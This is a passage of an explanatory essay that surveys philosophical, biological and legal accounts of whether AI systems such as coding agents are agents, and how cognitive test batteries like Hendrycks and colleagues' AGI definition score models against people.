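This result weakens an older argument against AI agency. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) argues that AI systems fail Davidson's test because their developers supply their representations, whereas genuine mental states must emerge from the system itself. Othello-GPT developed its own representation of the board, without its developers supplying one, because this helped it predict moves.

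Desires are harder to establish. For Goldstein and Levinstein, the crucial issue is whether a model's output is stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, are more pessimistic. They argue that agents built on language models inherit the models' unpredictability, false statements and openness to manipulation, so people should not assume that these agents can sustain coherent goals, even with added memory and tools. Some of this evidence is already dated, since the newer models in Menon and colleagues' fund-management test hardly drifted from their goal unless they took over from a model that had already drifted.

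The answer also depends on what a desire is. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Davidson agreed with Dennett that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that others can interpret as rational in light of them. The paper discusses a language model that controlled a character in a simulated town. The character's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. On this view, the character wants a party if it acts in many different situations as someone who wanted one would. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies the same theory to models that introduce new names and use them to refer to things. Beliefs, desires and intentions explain this behaviour more easily than the details of the software do, so the paper concludes that anyone who gives the theory some credence should become more confident that language models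 have these states.

### Learning, and looking ahead

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin uses how a system learned to judge whether it has goals. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory, in which behaviour counts as action if the system learned to produce it in response to an internal state, partly because that state indicated something in its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets is acting in this sense, but a thermostat that turns on the heating is not, because its makers built in the response to low temperature.

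Dretske's theory also seems to imply that AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to label photographs, is an agent. Butlin objects that AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but no goal. Unlike systems trained by reward, it cannot learn to do something now for the sake of what this will make possible later, because its labels have no effect on which picture comes next.

Suppose that a player in a video game can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door, which scores nothing but leads to a chest worth 10. In a common method called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s. After each action, it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error:

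R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and the system corrects half of each error. When it first opens the chest, the error is 10, so its estimate for that action rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate for the door rises to 2.25. This is already more than the coin can be worth, so the system now ranks the door above the coin, even though opening the door earns no immediate reward.

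Butlin's criterion would exclude a language model that has only learned to predict existing text, because its guesses don't affect which word comes next. Training a model with rewards on long tasks could produce an agent, because an early edit may improve the final score only by making a later step possible.

The figure of 2.25 does not record why the door is worth opening, so if somebody emptied the chest, the system would keep opening the door until its estimates had fallen. Another kind of system uses a model of its environment to search ahead, working out before it moves that the door leads to the chest and the chest holds 10 points. Once its model showed an empty chest, it would take the coin immediately. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems trained by reward can be minimal agents, and that those which search ahead can do something that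 may reasonably be called acting for reasons. In Davidson's terms, the prediction plays the part of a belief and the value of the outcome plays the part of a desire.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, in which the essential property of agency is the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, chooses a move without searching, so it could be one of Butlin's minimal agents but would probably not be an agent at all under this definition.

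A coding agent often predicts in writing what each possible edit would do before picking one, which amounts to a search over future outcomes. It acts for a reason only if those predictions guide its choice, and sometimes they don't. In Everitt and colleagues' block-building tests, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not follow its own advice. People also ignore their own resolutions sometimes, but someone who always did so could hardly count as acting for reasons.

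### Conditions drawn from living things

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed conditions for agency that mention neither beliefs nor desires. They reviewed existing definitions and found a common core, "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms". They then asked what a system must be like for each part of that phrase to be literally true.

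To be a system in its own right, an agent must define its own boundary. A table, a pen and a lamp form a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A clock's parts are connected, but what counts as part of the clock still depends on its use to somebody, and Barandiaran and colleagues think the same is true of most robots. If an observer always had to draw the boundary, a second observer would have to draw one around the first, and so on without end.

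An agent must also be the source of its activity, though it need not supply most of the energy. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind but steers with slight movements of its wings, and flying to a tree this way is surely something the bird does. Finally, an agent must regulate its activity according to norms, which are standards by which things can go well or badly for it.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the cell's components, including the membrane that separates it from the water. It swims by its own activity, and sugar is good for it because the chemistry that makes it a distinct thing would stop without food. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the conditions do not mention being alive. Barandiaran and colleagues state that the necessary kind of organisation is not restricted to living organisms.

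*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the conditions to language models. A model's activity neither produces the model nor directly affects it, and the model does not generate its own norms or goals. It also partly fails the condition on activity, because it does not start and sustain its interaction with the world. The paper compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing.

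A coding agent with tools and saved notes does somewhat better than a bare model. The table also gives verdicts for the coding agent and a thermostat.

| | Bacterium | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines its own boundary | Yes, its metabolism builds the cell | No, a factory assembles it | No, engineers assemble the model, software and tools |
| Is the source of its activity | Yes, it swims and steers | Hardly, it switches when the temperature crosses a set point | Partly, it waits for a job and then chooses its steps |
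| Has norms of its own | Yes, those of staying alive | No, the resident chooses the temperature | No, developers and users choose its goals |

Longin, by contrast, argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. They have identifiable hardware and software, they use computing resources to affect their surroundings, and their programmers give them a goal, such as reducing errors. But these are weaker versions of the conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues require the system to make its own boundary and generate its own norms, whereas Longin accepts a boundary that an observer can identify and a goal that a programmer supplies. A thermostat would also meet these weaker conditions, and Longin complains that the resulting notion of agency is too broad to tell AI systems apart.

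The biological conditions explain why success matters to the system, which the tests of prediction and adaptation leave out. A bacterium dies if it finds no sugar, whereas nothing happens to a coding agent if its code fails a test. It is less clear that agency requires such a stake. A hunger striker acts very deliberately, but on norms that work against her survival. A coding agent that sold its repairs, rented servers with the money and shut down if it could not pay would come much closer to meeting the biological conditions than the same software run by a company. It would still choose which line to edit in exactly the same way.

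Biologists also disagree about the word "agency." An essay in Quanta Magazine (2026) takes it as uncontroversial that living things are goal-directed, but leaves open whether calling this agency helps research or distracts from finding out how organisms work.

### Goals that other people choose

The historian Yuval Harari has said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) replies that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself. Margaryan argues that machines currently do none of this and should remain under human control as means to human purposes.

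Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of doing otherwise, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. In Rehak's view, AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers add. When a system does not serve its purpose, its makers change it. Rehak argues that calling such a system an agent diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy it for their own ends.

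Three of these arguments against AI agency are weaker than the others. Othello-GPT is evidence against the claim that AI systems have no internal representation of a situation. If determinism ruled out agency, people with deterministic brains would not be agents either. Retraining a system to serve someone else's purposes does not rule out agency, because employers also retrain staff to serve the firm's purposes, and the staff remain agents. The remaining arguments are that an agent must decide consciously and that its goals must come from inside.

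An accountant preparing her employer's tax return is pursuing someone else's goal, yet she is clearly an agent. A critic can reply that she adopted the goal for her own reasons, such as her salary, and could resign. The coding agent earns no salary and has no life outside its work that would require one.

Animals are a harder case for the critic, because their most basic goals, such as a monkey's desire for food, also came from outside. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) argues that something has to set any autonomous system in motion, and that a designer provides its first goals, whether that designer is a programmer or, metaphorically, "mother nature". The critic might answer that evolution has no purposes, so the monkey's hunger serves the monkey, while a coding agent's goal serves its user. But a sheepdog rounding up a flock is an agent, even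 though farmers bred sheepdogs to want to herd sheep for the farmers' benefit.

The critic's best reply is that agency depends on whether a system can revise its goals, not on who supplied them. An accountant may decide that the company's tax scheme is wrong and refuse to file the return, and a sheepdog may lose interest in sheep. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still specify most goals of AI agents, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Agents in nature also revise their final goals, which helps them adapt when circumstances change. But Chai and Railton regard goals supplied from outside as a feature of current AI systems that could change, not as part of the general idea of agency.

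This version of the objection is much better than the claim that a borrowed goal makes something a tool, but it is harder to test. If a developer trains a model to question its instructions or refuse some of them, the critic can attribute the refusals to the developer. To be consistent, the critic would also have to attribute people's refusals to the parents and schools that taught them when to refuse.

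Rehak's worry about responsibility does not require denying that AI systems are agents. A company usually has to answer for what its employees do at work, even though they are agents. It could answer for its AI systems in the same way, whether or not they count as agents.

### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes almost the opposite view from Rehak. He argues that language models are agents but lack intelligence. In his view, people have separated the ability to act successfully from any need to understand or reflect, which makes the models "intelligence-free agents". The philosopher Maud van Lier disputes both "intelligence-free" and "agents".

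van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, argues that a chatbot does not produce meaningful text alone. A user must write a suitable prompt, judge the result and correct it. The text is therefore the work of a collaborative agent made up of a person and a machine, in which the person supervises, and this combined agent has plenty of intelligence. The argument suited the chatbots of 2023 better than it suits current systems. When a coding agent runs overnight and an automatic test checks its work, the person's contribution may shrink to a bug report in the evening and a glance at the result next morning.

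Van Lier's other objection has held up better. In earlier work with Jeff Sanders, Floridi defined an agent as a system that initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power on its environment. They acknowledged that this definition does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. Van Lier replies that "agent" then means no more than "cause" or "force", and that any further distinction has to come from adjectives such as "rational" or "moral". Floridi and Sanders do add three stricter criteria, so the objection applies only to their broadest definition. Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar complaint about Floridi's account of language models. They argue that a system's output is not an action merely because the system produced it, just as being pushed towards a bicycle by the wind is an event, whereas reaching for the bicycle is an action.

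Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil offer a threshold that avoids this problem without requiring life or consciousness. In their model, things can be "up to" an agent. For example, it may be up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table, but not whether to shed hair. What an agent does depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its repertoire of possible actions, and its environment. Its actions change these factors in turn.

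Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also require an agent to develop new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. A capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone may then try to crack open objects it has never seen another monkey try. Some octopuses find that they catch more prey alongside certain fish, and may begin their next hunt by looking for such fish. Observers who know the species can predict the range of such behaviour, but they cannot fully predict what one animal will do without having followed its whole history. By this standard a bacterium, the model case of an agent for Barandiaran and colleagues, is not an agent, because its responses seem to depend on its kind and not on its individual experience.

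Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged in 2024 that language models did not yet meet the threshold either. The simulated townspeople came closest, since each one's actions changed its memories and plans, but they acted only in a closed world and often made memory errors. Coscientist, a system that used a language model to plan and run real chemistry experiments, acted in the open world but was still more like a tool. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggested combining the two designs.

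A current coding agent with saved notes is roughly that combination. Two copies of one model can accumulate different notes and then handle the same job differently, much as two monkeys might. Whether the agent develops new goals is less certain. If, while fixing the sales tax, it notices that invoices use the same function and makes a note to check them, it has adopted an aim that nobody gave it. This aim still serves the original job, but the monkey's interest in new objects also serves an existing goal if the monkey is looking for food. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do not say how far a new goal must depart from the old one, so the threshold is imprecise.

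### Whether the verdict depends on a choice of frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that applying the biological conditions requires first making some arbitrary choices, which they call a reference frame. They list four conditions because they treat having a goal and adapting one's behaviour to reach it as separate conditions.

The argument about boundaries uses an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person explores a room with a stick, the stick can be counted as part of the person or of the surroundings. An AI system has many more possible boundaries. An investigator could draw the boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and which policy counts as best for the system may depend on that choice.

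Whether the coding agent counts as an agent can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. Suppose that last week it saved a note about the invoices. If the boundary encloses only the model, last week's work has not changed the system, because the weights are the same and the note is part of the environment. The system then lacks the individual history that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require, so it is not an agent. If the boundary also encloses the notes, the system has such a history and may count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly changed the verdict on a thermostat by counting it together with the process that created it.

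The other three conditions need choices too:

- Whether a system is the source of its action depends, as in Kenton and colleagues' thermometer example, on which variables an investigator includes.
- Some goal fits almost any behaviour, as McGregor and colleagues' theorem suggests. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have exactly that as its goal, so an investigator needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
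- A policy that gives different responses to different inputs looks adaptive, but it also looks fixed, since it always gives the same response to the same input.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency itself is relative to a frame. Something can be relative to a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track, and both figures are correct. But physicists have rules for converting one figure into the other, and they know which quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues have nothing comparable yet. They say they have not defined frames mathematically or proved their main claim, and that it is unclear how to choose a frame. They suggest that one could prefer the frame that best predicts or explains the system, which would lead back to Dennett's test.

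Abel and colleagues' argument about boundaries also works better for machines than for organisms. An observer can draw a line through the middle of a bacterium, but the cell's chemistry maintains its membrane in one place regardless. Barandiaran and colleagues gave this as their reason for requiring a system to define its own boundary. To answer them, Abel and colleagues would need to show that the membrane is no better a boundary than any other line, and Bohr's stick does not show that. Engineers can put the boundary of a neural network almost anywhere, as the 2009 paper would lead one to expect of an artefact. Some choice remains even for living things, since it is not obvious whether the bacteria in a person's gut are part of that person.

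The criteria for agency remain usable for AI systems despite frame-dependence, as long as a verdict specifies its frame. Someone who says that Claude or GPT is or is not an agent should state whether they mean the model alone or the model with its notes and tools, over what period, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Many disagreements would then end, because one person is describing a set of weights and the other a system that has been running for a week.

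## Agency as a matter of degree

Even when people agree that they are discussing a coding agent together with its notes and tools, they learn little from classifying it as an agent, because a bacterium may also qualify. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung argues that a yes-or-no account is uninformative if it reserves agency for people or grants it to nearly every animal and AI system, because it then cannot describe how animals and AI systems differ from one another. Dung instead proposes an agency profile that rates a system separately on each of five dimensions.

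Researchers who study harm have more practical reasons for using scales. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) wanted to challenge the view that developers fully control what their systems do. Because academic fields define agency differently, they listed characteristics that tend to increase it rather than setting a threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, add that different properties call for different precautions. For example, a system that runs without supervision may need continuous monitoring, while one with complicated goals needs better ways to check whether it did what people wanted.

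### What the scales measure

Floridi and Sanders's broadest definition of an agent would include an earthquake, but they also give stricter criteria. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) requires interactivity (the system changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomy (it can change its state without one) and adaptability (it can change the rules by which its state changes). None of these criteria requires a goal. A program that answered messages, changed its state without input and rewrote its own rules at random would satisfy all three without trying to achieve anything. Wissuchek and Zschech notice this omission in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) and add Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement for norms or goals.

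Chan and colleagues count goal-directedness, long-term planning and directness of impact among the characteristics that make a system more agentic. Directness of impact is how far a system affects the world without a person in between. Their most distinctive characteristic is underspecification, which is how far a system can achieve a goal without being told how. Someone writing a literature review with a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and compile the results, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. Chan and colleagues leave out learning, so a system that never changes can still rate highly. They also deny that autonomy is enough for agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product they are making, and Chan and colleagues do not count them as agents.

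Dung's dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Efficacy is close to Chan and colleagues' directness of impact. Autonomy combines starting to act without a prompt with relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge, though a system could easily have one without the other. Intentionality draws on the philosophers' standard of acting for reasons. To be sure of meeting that standard, a system must have beliefs that it can combine flexibly and revise, and it must be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung deliberately leaves out consciousness, because otherwise any doubt about whether a system was conscious would become a doubt about whether it was an agent.

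In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) seek to measure agency separately from intelligence, using independent operation, goal persistence and preference rigidity. A system operates independently if it makes reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification, and its goals are persistent if it tries another approach when the first one fails. Preference rigidity is how consistently it keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks, regardless of what each task requires. Rigidity is an odd criterion because a coding agent that used the same kind of repair for every bug would rate higher on it, whereas Floridi and Sanders count the ability to change one's rules in favour of agency. Boddy and Joseph also leave out what the system can affect, so removing all its permissions need not lower its rating.

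One proposal is to train probes to read each dimension of agency from a model's activations, then shift the activations to increase or decrease that dimension. The method still needs testing, because a probe might track something else, such as the model's confidence.

Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions of agency: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which is consistency of memory, context and intent over time. They omit acting for reasons, but connect their dimensions to existing tests. One of these tests, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. The index is a reasonable measure of skill, but a system can use tools badly and still be an agent. Boddy and Joseph make the same criticism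 of agent benchmarks in general, which mostly measure how well a system completes tasks.

### Levels of autonomy

All five lists include some kind of independence from people, but the kind varies. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* treats autonomy as depending on several things, including how far a system directs itself, how far it can manage without help and where people deploy it.

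Kasirzadeh and Gabriel nevertheless put it on a single scale, which they adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

- **0:** The system can act only as a person dictates.
- **1:** It can do one task automatically.
- **2:** It can do a range of tasks, but a person must be ready to take over at any time.
- **3:** It does most tasks alone and relies on a person for critical decisions.
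- **4:** It does everything alone in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it in others.
- **5:** It does everything without oversight.

A coding agent can move up this scale when its owner switches on automatic approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not recommend level 5 unless the system's abilities are limited, its aims are reliably in line with people's, and its effects are contained.

They rate ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2 because it composes its answers independently. Dung says ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone prompts it. Both are right about how the system behaves, and they disagree only about whether autonomy requires starting to act without a prompt.

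*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) uses "autonomous" in yet another sense, for an agent whose behaviour nobody still has the authority to direct. By that definition, a self-driving car is not autonomous if its owner chooses the destination and can override the trip, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Waymo's driverless cars at level 4.

### Rating three systems

The ratings below apply Dung's definitions to the thermostat, the chatbot and the coding agent, from 0 (none) to 3 (high). They are illustrative judgements, although the chatbot's zeros for autonomy and efficacy follow Dung's own assessment of language models without tools.

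| Dimension | Thermostat | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Efficacy | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Intentionality | 0 | disputed | disputed |

Dung lets us say that one system has more agency than another if it rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the coding agent has more agency than the chatbot, assuming it rates at least as high on intentionality, which seems safe when the same model can run both. But it does not have more agency than the thermostat, which rates higher on efficacy. Dung defines high efficacy as acting directly on the physical world without help or supervision, as the thermostat does. The coding agent acts on software, and people usually supervise it.

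Most readers will think that something has gone wrong here. The problem is most likely Dung's definition of efficacy, which depends on the absence of human help and not on how much the system can change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition considers both the size of a system's effects and the kind of environment it acts in. This helps less than one might expect, because a system with minor effects in a physical environment still gets level 3 out of 5. A thermostat would therefore get the same level they give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

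The thermostat's 1 for goal-directedness matters even more, because the whole comparison depends on this borderline rating. Dung holds that a system has a goal only if attributing one helps people to predict, understand or control it. A thermostat's rule is about as simple as its goal, so someone could reasonably lower the rating to 0. Dung also holds that the other four dimensions presuppose at least minimal goal-directedness, so the thermostat's remaining ratings would then fall to 0 as well, and the coding agent would rank higher.

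### Why no total is neutral

An obvious way to compare any two profiles is to add up the ratings, but this requires deciding how much each dimension counts. Take two invented systems rated on autonomy and planning. A warehouse robot has the profile (3, 1), because it works alone for months but looks only a step ahead. A research assistant has the profile (1, 3), because it plans weeks of experiments but asks permission for each one. If autonomy has weight w and planning has weight 1 − w, their totals are

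robot: 3w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 2w

assistant: 1w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2w

The robot is more of an agent than the assistant if w is greater than one half, and less of one if w is below one half. Observing either system further would not settle what w should be.

Equal weights give both systems a total of 2, but this tie depends on the numbers chosen for the levels. The ratings only put systems in order, so a 3 means more autonomy than a 2 but doesn't show how much more. If the scale's designer had numbered the top level of autonomy 5 instead of 3, the same robot would lead by 3 to 2 under equal weights.

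Real systems can also each score higher than the other on different dimensions. On autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at 3, 3, 4 and 3, and a Waymo car at 4, 4, 4 and 2. If the scores are simply added, the car leads 14 to 13. If generality counted three times, Claude would lead 19 to 18. Someone who thinks agency has nothing to do with breadth of ability would leave generality out, and the car would lead 12 to 10.

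Some systems can be compared without weighting the dimensions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools rates higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on three of the four dimensions and equals it on generality, so it ranks higher overall whatever the weights. When each system rates higher on some dimension, the purpose of the comparison can often determine the weights. An insurer estimating the damage a system might do, for example, has good reason to give efficacy more weight than planning. But nobody has found a set of weights that is right for every purpose, and overall scores on batteries of cognitive tests have the same problem.

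### Whether there is a minimum

Ferreira accepts that agency comes in degrees but insists on a minimum. A system must have all five of the following, at least in part:

- **Standing intent:** It has commitments that last beyond the present moment.
- **Situated perception:** It keeps track of its situation.
- **Significance appraisal:** It weighs how much the situation matters.
- **Constrained selection:** It chooses among permitted actions.
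- **Feedback with revision:** Results change what it does later.

If one is missing, the system is not an agent, however capable it is in other ways.

Ferreira scores each element 1 if it is fully present, one half if it is partly present and 0 if it is absent. The average of these five and four others, such as judging when to act, is 22% for a thermostat, 33% for a chatbot without memory and 56% for a coding agent. Only the coding agent meets the minimum. The thermostat fails on appraisal because it only compares the temperature with its setting. The chatbot weighs requests, for instance when it refuses a harmful one, but it judges only the text in front of it. Ferreira requires appraisal to draw on something more, such as memory, a standing goal or a prediction of an action's effects. A coding agent meets this requirement when, before running a risky command, it considers what the command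 would do to its task.

The percentage does not determine whether a system counts as an agent. Ferreira also scores older approaches to designing software, including one in which a program weighs the benefit of stepping in against the disruption to its user. A system built only on that approach would score 61% but not count as an agent, because it has no constrained selection, while a system built only on a model of beliefs, desires and intentions would score 44% and count as one.

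A minimum and a scale are therefore compatible. Someone must be alive to be healthy, but living people vary widely in health. Dung also combines the two, requiring minimal goal-directedness of any agent and letting agents vary along the five dimensions. The thermostat's 22% must mean that it has some of the structures of an agent, not that it is 22% of an agent. Chan and colleagues set no minimum, which leaves open whether very simple systems have a little agency or none.

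Researchers who agree that agency has a minimum threshold can still disagree about where it is. Dung's is low enough to include bacteria and chess programs, while Bent's also requires planning and a lasting record. Ferreira is mainly interested in assistants that accompany a user all day and must judge whether anything deserves an interruption, so it makes sense to treat appraisal as essential for them. It is less obvious that a system with one simple job would need appraisal to count as an agent.

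Ferreira's minimum also contains a smaller version of the problem it is meant to solve, because appraisal comes in degrees and somebody has to decide how little of it counts as "partly present". An assistant with memory and tools gets 39% and passes, though its scores differ from the chatbot's only in that its appraisal is partial rather than absent. Ferreira acknowledges that such cases are close and recommends that evaluators mark any score near this boundary that could change the verdict.

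### Why law needs a cut-off

Lawmakers have to draw lines even where a property is a matter of degree, because a judge cannot rule that two companies have 60% of a contract. They can draw a line for a particular purpose without deciding what agency is.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law for US states. Illinois's version defines an "electronic agent" in *815 ILCS 333/2* as a program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". Federal law defines the term almost identically in *15 U.S.C. § 7006*. Under the Tennessee Code's *Automated Transaction* provision, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms.

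This cut-off depends on human review, so it tests autonomy. A thermostat that ordered heating oil whenever the tank ran low would be an electronic agent, although it would fail Ferreira's minimum and most philosophers' definitions. A sophisticated coding agent that waited for its owner to approve every purchase would probably not be one. This is sensible for contracts, because an oil company that receives an automated order needs to know whether it can rely on the order, however intelligent the program is.

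The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, uses "agent" in the older sense of someone who acts for a principal. According to its commentary, a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal, only an instrument of the people who use it. The test is whether something is a legal person, so a thermostat, a chatbot and a coding agent all fail it. This does not conflict with the rule on "electronic agents", which can make contracts for their users without being agents in the Restatement's sense, much as a signature stamp can bind its owner.

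The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Whether a system meets the definition depends mostly on the inference requirement, which excludes a thermostat that follows a rule written by its maker but includes both chatbots and coding agents, even though their autonomy differs greatly. The Act's stricter duties depend mainly on what a system is for and how risky that use is, so a more autonomous system does not automatically face tougher rules.

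Boddy and Joseph go further, proposing that regulators set a maximum level of agency and bar companies from developing or deploying systems above it. If that limit applied to a total of several ratings, regulators would have to choose weights, and a developer could stay under it by lowering whichever rating was easiest to change, even if that did not make the system safer. Separate limits for each rating avoid this. Regulators could require an override for any system above a certain level of autonomy, and safety tests for any system that acts directly on the physical world, without deciding which of two systems is more of an agent.

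## How batteries of cognitive tasks compare AI with people

General ability looks easier to measure than agency, because psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for over a century and machines can take many of the same tests. A cognitive battery is a set of these tests, each measuring a different ability. The two best-known batteries for AI each divide general ability into ten parts, but the parts differ, and so do the methods for comparing machines with people.

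### From one test to many

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a single test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is the machine. The judge can raise any subject, from poetry to chess, so Turing thought that success would be a sign of general ability. But the result is only a pass or a fail, which depends on the judge and doesn't show what a failing machine lacks. The test also measures resemblance to people more than ability. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect sums would give it away. Tests of one skill avoid this problem but don't measure breadth. AlphaGo, for example, could beat the best human Go players but could do nothing else.

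Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went to the other extreme in 2007 with a measure that covers every possible test at once. They defined the universal intelligence of a system with policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

An environment here is anything a program can simulate that takes in the system's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the system can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit program has the same weight as 1,024 with 20-bit programs. Orseau, Legg and colleagues later weighted devices in much the same way.

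The formula captures generality because a system must do well in a great many environments to get a high score. However, it assumes that the system being scored is already an agent, with a policy that chooses actions and receives rewards, so it can rank agents but cannot show whether something is one. Even a thermostat would get a score once someone decided how to connect its sensor and switch to each environment.

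Nobody can calculate the score either, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can work out K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language, so the weights are less neutral than they look. People cannot take infinitely many tests, so there would be no human score to compare with a machine's.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

Psychologists give many different tests to the same people and use factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the link is strongest between similar tests, such as two tests of vocabulary. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which organises over a century of these results into three layers. The top layer is a single general factor, the middle layer has 16 broad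 abilities, such as reasoning and short-term memory, and the bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used this theory to define AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They included ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and left out physical ones such as touch and movement. They describe the tasks and give examples rather than setting a fixed exam. Anyone can try the tasks on a system and judge the results, so two graders may arrive at different totals. They gave two OpenAI models the following scores.

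| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding rules from examples, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, most images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | False statements, some kinds of fluency |
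| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Spatial reasoning, scanning, some perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5's total is 57% (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3). It gained 30 points over GPT-4, 19 of them in reasoning, mathematics and hearing.

Weighting the ten abilities equally gives odd weights to the tasks within them. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a pointer quickly. The planning example is a 14-day trip to three cities with fixed lengths of stay, a limited choice of flights and a friend to meet on certain days. The pointer example is drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

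GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which is tested with tasks that require a system to learn something and recall it later. For example, a user might ask for an address mentioned earlier in the day, or for the main conflict in a film shown the previous weekend. A coding agent that uses the same model but saves notes between sessions could probably recall the address. The score therefore depends partly on whether the grader tests the model alone or with its notes, and the same choice can decide whether a system counts as an agent.

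These scores date from October 2025, and the models have changed a great deal since. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, put GPT-5 at 150 on its release in August 2025. The best model had reached about 162 by June 2026 and 174 by November. But Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, relies on the 2025 scores. The 57% score describes a model that is over a year old, so it does not measure the current distance to AGI.

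### How much the total depends on the arithmetic

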